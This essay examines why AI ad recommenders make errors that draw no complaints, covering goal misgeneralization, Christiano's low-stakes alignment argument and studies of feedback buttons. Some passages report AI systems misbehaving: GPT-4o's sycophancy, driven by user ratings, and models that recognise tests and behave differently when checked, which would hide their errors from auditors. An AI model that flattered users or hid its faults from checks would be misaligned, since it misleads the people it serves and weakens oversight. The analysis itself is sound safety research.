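An ad company could run a simpler test by collecting repair articles the model has never seen and showing readers either a smartwatch ad or a tool kit ad at random. Suppose 1 percent of readers click the tool kit ad and 0.4 percent click the smartwatch ad. A model that still ranks the smartwatch first has learned something other than what gets clicks. If a few hundred of these cases are enough to correct the model, it was capable of doing better, and the error meets Shah and colleagues' conditions, taking clicks as the intended goal. But if the smartwatch ad gets more clicks, the test can't show which goal the model learned, because matching topics and seeking clicks lead to the same ranking.

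Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services, has reported a deployed recommender that learned another kind of proxy. The system shows each person one marketing offer at a time. *Breaker* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that the system's click forecasts depended mainly on who the person was. The most important piece of information about the offer ranked only seventh, and the most important one about the person counted six times as much. Adding all the information about the offers reduced log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts, by just 0.00005.

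Some people click on almost anything, and a model that identifies them can make good forecasts. But a forecast that depends only on the person is the same for every offer, so it can't help to choose between them. Wang and colleagues' remedy was to sort people into clusters C of similar users and forecast the response Y of user U to item I as

P(Y | U, I) = Σ Q(Y | U, I, C) · P(C | U),

where the sum runs over the clusters and Q is a separate forecast for each. People within a cluster resemble one another, so the model has to look for differences among the offers. The corrected system serves tens of millions of people a day. The original fault fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely, since it didn't depend on any change after training. It is also possible that the offers, which staff wrote by hand from a limited set, differed too little for people to care which one they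 saw.

Newer recommenders built on language models also take shortcuts. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that they rely more than an older generative model on what it calls one-hop memorization, roughly the recall of direct links between items in the training data. A pretrained language model relied on it more than the same model with random starting weights, so general knowledge of the world evidently doesn't stop a model from taking this shortcut.

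### Is this just a name for a defect?

An engineer might object that these are all ordinary product defects. Statisticians have long known about spurious correlations, and a team that finds watch ads on repair pages will add repair pages to the training data whether or not anyone calls the problem misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues concede part of this, writing that training could produce either the intended goal or another one and that their account can't predict which. Their account also doesn't require a goal inside the model, so a determined observer could describe many faults as the competent pursuit of some goal.

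The misgeneralization idea predicts where errors will cluster. If a model has learned to match topics, it should make few errors where the topic indicates the reader's purpose, as on a page of watch reviews, and many where it doesn't, as in repair guides, manuals and school essays. Errors from a random defect would be spread more evenly. An auditor could test this by comparing pages on the same topic that people read for different purposes. SE Ranking's figures can't test it, because they measure ads on the wrong topic, which a model good at matching topics would seldom choose.

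A better model may not fix goal misgeneralization, even though better models usually make fewer mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that greater capability can make the problem worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, an ad system that gets better at matching topics might replace a generic smartwatch ad on the repair page with one for a 1940s-style smartwatch, which fits the page's topic more closely but is no more useful to the reader.

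Adding the right training cases may work much better than making the system more capable. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that favors training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The method is promising, though current versions don't prevent every case. An ad company would first need to know which pages separate topic from purpose, and it can't identify them from clicks alone.

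The term "misgeneralization" is useful if someone has shown that the system was able to do better and that its training rewarded the right thing. For an ordinary smartwatch ad, the simpler explanation that the company trained the system on clicks is usually enough.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

If each error does almost no harm, a company might reasonably let the system make mistakes and learn from them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the theory behind this in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions", so we care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

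His argument, with the steps separated, runs as follows:

1. Each error is cheap, and so is the total damage the system can do before its next retraining.
2. People or other systems judge the outputs that the system actually produces, or a sample of them.
3. Those judgments go back into training.
4. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining restores its performance before much harm accumulates.

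Correcting a system while people use it is appealing because nobody has to foresee every tricky case. If people start asking a chatbot for help repairing watches, it will make mistakes in those conversations, get corrected, and adapt.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system produces output y at time t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the largest possible difference in this utility between any two outputs, k the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

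O(ρk√T),

where O means "up to a constant factor". Dividing by T gives an average shortfall of ρk/√T per decision, so a hundred times as many decisions means a tenth of the average loss. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for a simple class of training problems, called convex. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but says the argument there is heuristic.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In their plan, two copies of the system debate whether each answer or action is right, partly simulated human judgment settles the debate, and the company keeps retraining the system on the results. Their case for safety depends on four claims: training has taught the system to debate well, good debating leads to mostly correct answers, the error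 rate stays low during use, and the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate. They say the case isn't strong with current techniques, but it shows that the low-stakes argument assumes every answer and action is judged.

### No verdict, no correction

Advertising largely satisfies the assumption that each mistake does little harm. A person who sees an irrelevant ad loses a second or two. There are exceptions, such as a gambling ad shown to someone trying to quit, which could do real damage, and they matter because ρ is a maximum. But for the woman with the stopped watch, the smartwatch ad is about as harmless as an error can be.

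When she scrolls past the ad, nobody judges whether it suited her purpose, so the system can't be trained on that judgment. It is trained on clicks instead, and those favor the smartwatch. Even if the company retrained it on clicks every hour, that would only make it more likely to show her the smartwatch.

Buhl and colleagues' version of the bound shows how much this matters. They add a term for mistakes that remain even when training has gone as well as it can:

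O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where ε′ is the share of cases in which the system is still wrong. The new term grows in proportion to T. Suppose a company retrains hourly, and treat each hour's ads as one decision, so that k = 1. If the training signal leaves the system wrong a tenth of the time, and the constants are ignored, both terms equal 10ρ after 100 hours. After 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the learning term has reached 100ρ and the term for uncorrected mistakes 1,000ρ.

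One obvious fix is to have a language model judge a sample of the ads, but its verdicts might not be informative. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) gave a capable language model people's viewing histories and a recommended row of titles, and asked it to explain why the person would play something and why they would skip it. The model argued confidently for both. Many of these opposing explanations remained after the researchers removed those containing false claims, because one could rest on the person's recent viewing and the other on their longer history. A judge with the same evidence as the recommender may therefore be unable to identify which purpose the person had.

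Correct feedback can also arrive too late. In Shah and colleagues' simulated Tree Gridworld, an agent earns points for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously, and while it is still clumsy, it always earns more by chopping faster. It eventually gets good enough to cut down nearly every tree, then earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back. Christiano's U would have penalized this overcutting because it includes the later effects of each decision, which counts of trees chopped or ads clicked leave out. If irrelevant ads gradually teach people to ignore the space below a chatbot's answer, clicks on today's ads won't measure that effect.

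Existing techniques may now be good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, as one commenter on *Low stakes alignment* argues. But they need judgments to learn from, and an ad company that earns money from clicks has no strong reason to pay for judgments of anything else.

### When small errors add up

The simplest way for small errors to add up is to affect many people. If 100 million people each lose one second a day to an irrelevant ad, the daily total is about 27,800 hours, or more than three years. It isn't obvious that this is a serious harm, since nobody loses more than a second a day. Someone who thinks losses matter only if an individual would notice them can reasonably disregard the total.

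Repeated errors are harder to dismiss than single ones. Suppose 1,000 people each see 100 ads and 10 percent of the ads are wrong. Each person could get ten wrong ads, or 100 people could get nothing but wrong ads. The company's error rate is 10 percent either way. Errors about what people want are likely to be somewhat concentrated, because the same mistaken assumption about a person can affect many ads. For example, a couple who have given up trying to have a child might see stroller ads for a year, which would be miserable even though no single ad would be worth reporting.

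Some groups can also get more than their share of the mistakes. A system that serves the most common purpose gives worse recommendations to people with unusual purposes, as happened to people with less common tastes in the language-model recommender whose average hit rate barely changed. Income may matter too, because lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads in the audit of ChatGPT with simulated accounts. If the mismatch rate is the same for everyone, those accounts would also see more mismatched ads.

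Most recommenders train on logs of what earlier ones showed, so a mistaken assumption can also pass from one version to the next. Language models have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. No failing test revealed the pattern, and a single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm.

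OpenAI eventually traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. The personality's reward tended to favor answers with creature words, so part of the cause was a wrong objective. But the habit also grew in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where no such reward applied. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own outputs helped spread the habit, and it found many examples in the training data for GPT-5.5.

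Retraining was slow to correct even this visible error. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than its predecessor did. The company noticed the problem because users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a researcher had personally seen a few mentions of goblins. Anyone reading an answer about tax would find a goblin odd, but an ad for the wrong purpose looks like any other ad, so a similar error in an ad system could last much longer.

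### A slow failure or a nuisance?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the pessimistic view of where this could lead. Machine learning strengthens trial and error, which works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time but much less well for goals like finding out what is true or living a good life. Christiano expects companies to get better at pursuing profit, and police forces to get better at reducing complaints and increasing people's reported sense of security. At first, improving these measures also serves what people want. Later, the best ways to improve them include manipulating customers and suppressing complaints.

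In this account, people notice and fix some of the problems until the systems become too complex for people to understand. Everyone may never agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong. Christiano similarly argued that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans can't understand. Advertising already has several of the conditions for this, including a measure that is easy to count, a purpose that is hard to quantify, and customers who seem satisfied because they don't complain.

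A skeptic can answer that people have long used powerful optimization without forgetting the things computers couldn't quantify, and that they generally notice when it gives them something they don't want. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a standard optimization method in the 1940s, once had a computer plan his diet. The plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day, so he went back to eating sensibly.

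Markets also correct errors that no individual reports. SE Ranking stopped its ChatGPT campaign because few clicks led to sign-ups, without knowing what any of the users had wanted. If poor matching is why visits from ChatGPT ads earn shops less than visits from Google search ads, advertisers will bid less until the matching improves, which gives OpenAI a reason to improve it. People who dislike the ads can ignore them, pay for a plan without them or use another chatbot. The woman with the stopped watch understands that the ad is wrong, whereas Christiano's scenario depends on failures that people can't understand.

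The skeptic has the stronger argument about today's ads. Nothing in the evidence suggests that irrelevant ads take away anyone's control over their life. But Dantzig could easily reject the diet because he could see the vinegar in it, and market pressure works best at correcting errors about people who might buy something. A company loses little by misreading someone who was never going to buy, so those errors could persist for as long as the business is profitable.

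### Would practice on cheap errors help with dangerous ones?

The case for practicing on ads is that the errors are plentiful and a person can often check them. A team can test a method for finding hidden errors, measure how many it missed, and try again, and the failures hurt almost nobody. Buhl and colleagues also think some of the methods and evidence from low-stakes settings may extend to high-stakes ones. They say their own checks might miss errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful," and ad systems produce many errors of roughly that kind.

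The goblins give this view some support, because OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing how its models behave. Tools that can trace a silly word to its source might also trace more serious failures, which can spread in a similar way. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes research in which training a language model on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made it misbehave broadly.

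In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were like car safety, where engineers crash test cars, drivers try them on quiet roads, and most faults show up before they kill many people. He fears that advanced AI will be more like the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who appeared clean for years because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. An AI system that passes its tests may be safe, or it may have become better at recognizing tests. Karnofsky adds that a system's good behavior while people are in control doesn't show how it would behave if it could take control itself.

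An ordinary ad ranker shows the same ads whether or not an auditor is checking them, so if it is wrong 1 percent of the time, a random check of 10,000 ads will find about 100 errors, provided the auditor can recognize them. If a system could identify the checked cases and behave well in them, the auditor would find no errors, however many cases they checked, and couldn't distinguish the system from a perfect one. Auditors can therefore learn from ad rankers how to find unreported errors, but not how to find errors that a system conceals.

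Some models already behave differently when they think they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that when GPT-5.5 had to choose between users' preferences and the grader's, it treated the choice as a test and sided with the users. This is why they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. The low-stakes argument also fails when a few errors could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues say that a company can't rely on retraining during use in that case, because the correction would come after the disaster.

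Low-stakes errors might still help researchers study concealment if ad systems become more sensitive to how companies grade them. Suppose a company starts training its ad-writing model against an LLM judge of relevance. The model could learn to serve people's purposes, or it could learn to write ads that the judge rates as relevant, such as a smartwatch ad that opens with a line about caring for old watches. Researchers could then test whether the model behaves differently when it expects the judge to grade its ads. A person could still look at the smartwatch ad and see that it doesn't help someone fix a stuck balance wheel.

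## Why wrong guesses draw no complaints

Even when a person can see that an ad is wrong, the company that chose it will probably never hear about it. A complaint helps only if someone sees the error, recognizes it as one, thinks it worth reporting and finds a way to report it, and the company then records the report as an error. If any of these steps fails, the result can be a silent failure, an error that triggers no complaint, alarm or visible change in the figures the company watches.

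The losses at each step multiply. Suppose a system shows a million ads chosen for the wrong purpose. People notice half of them and recognize half of those as wrong guesses. They care enough to act in 2 percent of those cases and find the right button half the time, and the company files a fifth of their reports under relevance. The number of complaints about relevance is then

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 500.

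The percentages are invented, but they show why a count of complaints is hard to interpret. The count would halve if the company made half as many mistakes or if people became half as willing to complain. OpenAI treats a 50 percent fall in ad dismissals since February as a sign that its ads are becoming more relevant, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026), but people may have got used to the ads.

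Each step looks different to the person, the advertiser and the operator:

| Step | The person | The advertiser | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the error | Sees the ad but not the guess behind it | Sees totals but no conversations | Has the ads and the conversations, but too many to read |
| Recognizing it | Easy for an obvious mismatch, hard for a flattering one | Hard to distinguish from a weak product or a high price | Needs a judgment of purpose, which clicks don't supply |
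| Thinking it worth the effort | Has lost a second or two | Often pays nothing for an ad that nobody clicks | Loses revenue by showing fewer ads |
| Having a channel | Can hide or report the ad | Can lower its bid or stop advertising | Can change the system |
| Counting it | At most one dismissal or report | One canceled campaign, with several possible reasons | A tiny change in an average |

### People see the ad but not the guess

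The best-known evidence on what people know about a system's guesses is now dated. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports a September 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 963 American adults with Facebook accounts. Participants logged in, opened the page listing the interests and traits Facebook had assigned them for advertisers, and answered questions about it. Seventy-four percent had not known the list existed. Fifty-nine percent said it described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27 percent said it did not. Most people with a wrong profile therefore probably had not known there was anything to dispute.

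The survey asked users to rate their list of categories as a whole, and a third of them had 21 or more categories. A list can contain many wrong entries and still be "somewhat" accurate, which was the most common answer. In an older study of advertising profiles from Google, Facebook and two other companies, participants were strongly interested in only 27 percent of the entries. An entry can be accurate without reflecting a strong interest, but the two results together suggest that people accept a profile as broadly accurate even when they don't care much about most of its entries.

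A more recent experiment, with data from May 2022, supports the same conclusion. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke and Golla (2023) showed 170 Google users some of their own past searches, videos and map lookups and asked which advertising interests Google would infer from them. Only 21 percent of the interests they chose appeared in Google's profiles of them. Participants tended to pick something specific, such as a sports team, where Google had a general label like "sports". Most of those who then saw their real profile found it at least somewhat accurate, and their concern about Google's data collection fell.

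A vague guess is hard to recognize as wrong. "Interested in wristwatches" accurately describes the woman repairing her grandfather's watch, so she would have no reason to correct it in a profile. The mistake comes later, when the system treats that interest as a wish to buy. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* describes two lists in ChatGPT's ad settings, one of ads the person has viewed and one of saved interests. Neither list would show her what the system inferred she was doing when it chose the smartwatch.

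Some errors are invisible to the people who might report them. A shopper can't complain that the results left out a watchmaker who repairs by mail, because she doesn't know he was an option. For the same reason, readers don't notice when a brand-safety tool, which tells advertisers whether a page is acceptable for their ads, wrongly blocks a news page.

### Leaving, complaining and scrolling on

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways a company learns that its product has got worse. Customers can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Someone who scrolls past a bad ad usually keeps using the service and doesn't complain, so the company gets neither signal.

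Both of the responses Hirschman describes would be more trouble for her than the error was. Reporting the ad might take her ten seconds and save her one, and most of the benefit would go to other people. To avoid ads, she would have to pay for a better plan, move to another chatbot or, according to *How to advertise on ChatGPT* (Deda, 2026), accept fewer daily messages on the free plan.

Few people expect ads to make them stop using free AI answer services. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a poll of 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, taken in February 2026 as the first ads appeared. Eighty-three percent said they would keep using free versions despite ads, and 6 percent said they would switch to a paid one. In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults published the same month, 63 percent agreed that ads would make them trust AI search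 results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. Forrester's sample was not representative, and both surveys relied on people's predictions of their own reactions. The two results are compatible, because people can trust a service less and still use it if they have no better free option.

Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the company loses its most useful critics. ChatGPT's pricing could have this effect. The people most annoyed by irrelevant ads have the most reason to buy an ad-free plan, and OpenAI would record each switch as a new subscription. Six percent is a small group, but it may include many of the people who would have complained.

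### Do feedback buttons work?

People who try to correct a recommender may find that it changes little. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested this on YouTube in a study published in 2022. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers supplied data through a browser extension. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send either one of four standard YouTube signals or, for a control group, nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked the pairs that were too similar.

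| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The first two figures come from Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* and the last two from Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Someone who presses "Not interested" and sees little change learns that the button isn't worth pressing and becomes less likely to complain later.

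Mozilla also tested whether people would complain more if complaining took less work. YouTube's own controls needed at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the button Mozilla added needed one. Volunteers who had the button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who didn't. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla left out everyone who had sent more than 50 pieces, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. These were volunteers for a project about regrettable recommendations, so they were probably keener to object than most people. But if saving a click or two can double the amount of feedback, a low count may be due more to the design of the menu than to the quality of the recommendations.

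In a newer test, TikTok's "Not Interested" button was more effective, but it is equally awkward to reach. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated accounts to receive cooking videos, then copied one account's viewing history to others so that they all started from the same point. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 recommendations for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped every one, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history. To find the button, a person has to open the Share menu or hold a finger down on the video.

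The experiment then covered cooking, fitness and sports betting in 15 runs. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten runs and about as well in the other five. When accounts began to watch the topic again, it came back in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping but in only five after "Not Interested". It isn't obviously wrong for a feed to respond to renewed viewing, but someone trying to give up betting wouldn't want it to. The simulated accounts were also more persistent than most people, since they rejected every video on the topic and never developed another interest.

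In this test, scrolling past unwanted videos cut their number by almost half without any complaint. TikTok's software measures how long people watch, so it can learn from a skipped video. An ad system learns far less when someone scrolls past an ad, because people scroll past good ads too.

### What a missing click reveals

Take the 1.3 percent click-through rate from SE Ranking's own campaign and the mismatch rate of about 14 percent from its larger study. Put those two figures together and suppose that people click mismatched ads half as often as the others. If c is the click-through rate of a matched ad, then

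0.86c + 0.14(c/2) = 0.93c = 1.3%,

so c is about 1.4 percent, and mismatched ads get 0.7 percent. Before anybody responds, the chance that a given ad is mismatched is 14 percent. After somebody doesn't click it, the chance is

0.14 × 0.993 / 0.987 ≈ 14.09%.

The missing click raises the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A click is more informative because it lowers the chance to about 7.5 percent, but clicks are rare.

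Now suppose the matching gets worse and 20 percent of ads are mismatched. The click-through rate becomes 0.9c, or about 1.26 percent. The share of bad ads has risen by more than 40 percent, and the figure on the operator's screen has fallen by four hundredths of a point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test that compares two versions of the system needs

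n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

impressions for each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates. That comes to about 1.1 million.

A large advertising business can collect that many impressions quickly, so sample size alone doesn't explain why operators miss such errors. But the calculation assumes a controlled test in which the two versions differ only in how well they match ads to people. The matching would usually worsen over months, while the company was also adding advertisers, countries and ad formats. A new picture format that raised clicks by 3.3 percent would cancel the drop.

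Errors that affect only a small part of the traffic are even harder to see in the overall click rate. Suppose questions about repairs make up 1 percent of impressions, and a software fault matches them with ads so unsuitable that nobody clicks. The overall rate falls from 1.3 to 1.287 percent, and detecting that drop takes about 12 million impressions for each version. An engineer who looked only at repair questions would need about 350, because the chance of getting no clicks on 350 ordinary impressions is about 1 percent. The data are plentiful, but somebody has to think of separating out the repair questions, and nothing in the overall figures would prompt anyone to do so. The retailer Target found this with a defect of its own.

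### What advertisers can tell from their results

An advertiser has much less data. SE Ranking's campaign produced only 1,263 clicks, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.23 to 1.37 percent for its click-through rate. The example's drop to 1.26 percent would fall within that range. One of the company's eight ad groups had only 857 impressions, enough to expect about 11 clicks.

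Deda describes how SE Ranking tried to prevent misunderstandings with negative keywords, which specify what an ad is not about. The company sells tools for "GEO", marketing aimed at AI answers, and had to keep its ads away from questions about geography. It also used negative keywords for "API" to avoid reaching people who only wanted a key for OpenAI's own software interface. These were sensible guesses, but the company had no report that could show which confusions had really occurred.

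Sales would be a better guide than clicks if they weren't so erratic. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser who measured a return of 20 percent could not rule out a loss of 30 percent or a gain of 70 percent.

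The reason is that most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. With that much variation, the number of people needed in each group to detect a 5 percent change in average sales is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 0.05² ≈ 630,000.

For a 1 percent change, it is nearly 16 million. If mismatched ads reduced a shop's sales by 1 percent, the shop would almost certainly never find out from its sales figures.

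Sellers of poor targeting data can stay in business when nobody reports their wrong guesses. In 2016, data brokers tracked people across websites and sold lists of, for example, "men aged 25 to 54". *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared the brokers' labels from that year with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. On average, only 24.4 percent of the people labeled as men aged 25 to 54 were in that group. About 26.5 percent of all internet users were, so an advertiser would have done slightly better by choosing people at random.

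That comparison may be a little unfair to the brokers, because it assumes the panel had the same share of men as the population. If the panel's share was smaller, a random choice would also have done worse. The brokers did better on interests. For example, 87.4 percent of the people they labeled as interested in sports actually were, compared with an estimated 67 percent of the public. But anyone who played, followed, attended or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested. When advertisers used software that chose both the data and the websites, they reached the right men 59 percent of the time, though for ordinary banner ads the extra cost outweighed the gain.

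Americans were spending an estimated $19.2 billion a year on this kind of data and related services. Neumann and colleagues conclude that buyers could hardly judge the data's quality without running their own experiments. The trade has changed since 2016, but accuracy is still uneven. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) used five field tests and 15 brokers to study how profiling varies with people's socioeconomic status.

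Advertisers do complain, and companies have more reason to listen to them than to one annoyed reader. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* reports that an executive at the agency DEPT said OpenAI's ad serving lacks transparency. Advertisers can also leave, as SE Ranking did. But they usually report only that an ad didn't sell, which could be because the AI misread what people wanted, or because of a high price, a dull picture or the wrong audience.

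### Mistakes that people like

In the cases so far, people knew the ad was wrong and didn't complain. Other errors please people, who then reward the errors with positive feedback. The clearest example comes from chatbots' answers rather than their ads.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had changed several things at once, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks these changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly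 off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released the update.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, April 25. Users complained that the model was fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

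A model can please its test users and annoy the public within days because a trial compares averages, whereas complaints come from the people who mind most. If 60 percent of users slightly prefer a flattering answer and 5 percent can't stand it, the average favors flattery, but 5 percent of ChatGPT's users can produce a lot of complaints. The change was also sudden, it affected all sorts of conversations at once, and anyone could quote the result. People could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. A badly matched ad is less likely to draw complaints because it differs from person to person, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and few people would bother to show a friend a dull smartwatch ad.

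Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since published evidence on a less noticeable version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could disempower people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgment, or leading them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe form, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

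The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average when people had acted against their values and noticed it. Some, for example, regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs still got higher ratings than average. Most of these people kept believing them, so they had no reason to be displeased.

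Those ratings don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. But the pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just a result of personal topics getting better ratings. In a separate experiment, the team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated up to 32 candidate answers for each. The team then selected the answers that scored highest on a preference model, which predicts what people will like. This hardly changed how often the answers were disempowering, so ordinary training on people's preferences may leave the problem largely unchanged.

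Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant for help repairing an old watch, and it replies that an old watch is rarely worth repairing and that someone with such a good eye for design deserves a better one. She might be flattered, buy the watch it recommends and rate the conversation highly. The sale and the rating would both count as successes, and training on them would make the assistant more likely to repeat the mistake.

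### When silence means that nothing is wrong

People often don't complain because the error is minor. The effort of reporting discourages complaints about trivial errors, but people still report serious ones, as OpenAI discovered within a weekend. Most people in the Pew survey thought their profile was accurate enough. Asking everybody about every ad would also do more harm than the errors do. If a mismatched ad wastes one second and 14 percent of ads are mismatched, the average loss is 0.14 seconds per ad. A question that takes three seconds to answer would waste about 21 times as much time.

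This is a good argument against pestering people, and it is probably right for most single ads. But the errors may still do harm when they accumulate or fall repeatedly on the same person. The filter also selects errors by how much they annoy people, which is a poor measure of harm when the error is flattering or the person never learns of it.

An operator could find out which explanation is correct. It could ask one person in a thousand the three-second question, which would take an average of 0.003 seconds per ad, and cover both what they were trying to do and whether they minded the ad. If people say the ad was wrong but they didn't care, then silence is roughly the good sign the company hopes it is. The operator could also give a random group an easier way to object, as Mozilla did. A large rise in reports about errors that people call upsetting or expensive would show that the effort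 of reporting had been preventing complaints that mattered.

Detecting slow effects takes a longer experiment. For several months, the operator could show one random group the usual ads and another group the same ads without those that human judges or a well-tested model label as mismatched. If both groups use the service equally and pay the same attention to later ads, the mismatches probably did little damage on average. The operator should still check the people who got the most mismatched ads, since an average could hide harm to people like the couple who saw stroller ads for a year. When people like the mistake, the operator has to ask them about it later. A buyer who is delighted with a new watch on the day may have returned it within a month, or may still have her grandfather's watch unrepaired in a drawer.

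## What audits of brand-safety tools found

Readers seldom report a badly placed ad, but many advertisers pay for brand-safety tools to judge the pages where their software buys ads. These tools look for some kinds of bad placement, such as an ad beside racist abuse. The best-known suppliers are DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). Outside auditors have found that the tools also make mistakes, most of which advertisers hadn't noticed.

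### How a tool rates a page

*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes how brand-safety tools work. The supplier's software collects an article's text, title and other details. Language-processing models and fixed rules then give the page a risk level in categories such as violence, drugs and adult content. The supplier stores these ratings on its servers.

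The main check, called a pre-bid check, happens before anyone buys the ad. When a reader opens the page, the advertiser's bidding software looks up the rating and stays out of the auction if the page fails the advertiser's requirements. A later check can happen after the advertiser wins. IAS says in *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report* that customers choose between blocking, which stops the ad if the page is unsuitable, and monitoring, which lets the ad appear and reports the problem afterward. An advertiser can also list publishers it always accepts, and that list overrides the ratings, according to DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024).

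An ad can therefore appear beside racist abuse because the tool misjudged the page or never rated it, or because the advertiser chose to monitor placements without blocking them or had put the publisher on its approved list. Someone who sees only the ad and the page can't tell which of these happened.

Which articles are safe to advertise beside also depends on the advertiser. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a beer company may want to avoid articles about alcoholism and drunk driving but not care about other risky subjects. A tool that groups a beer recipe with a fatal drunk-driving crash because both involve alcohol misjudges what the company wants.

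### Scandals and missing ads

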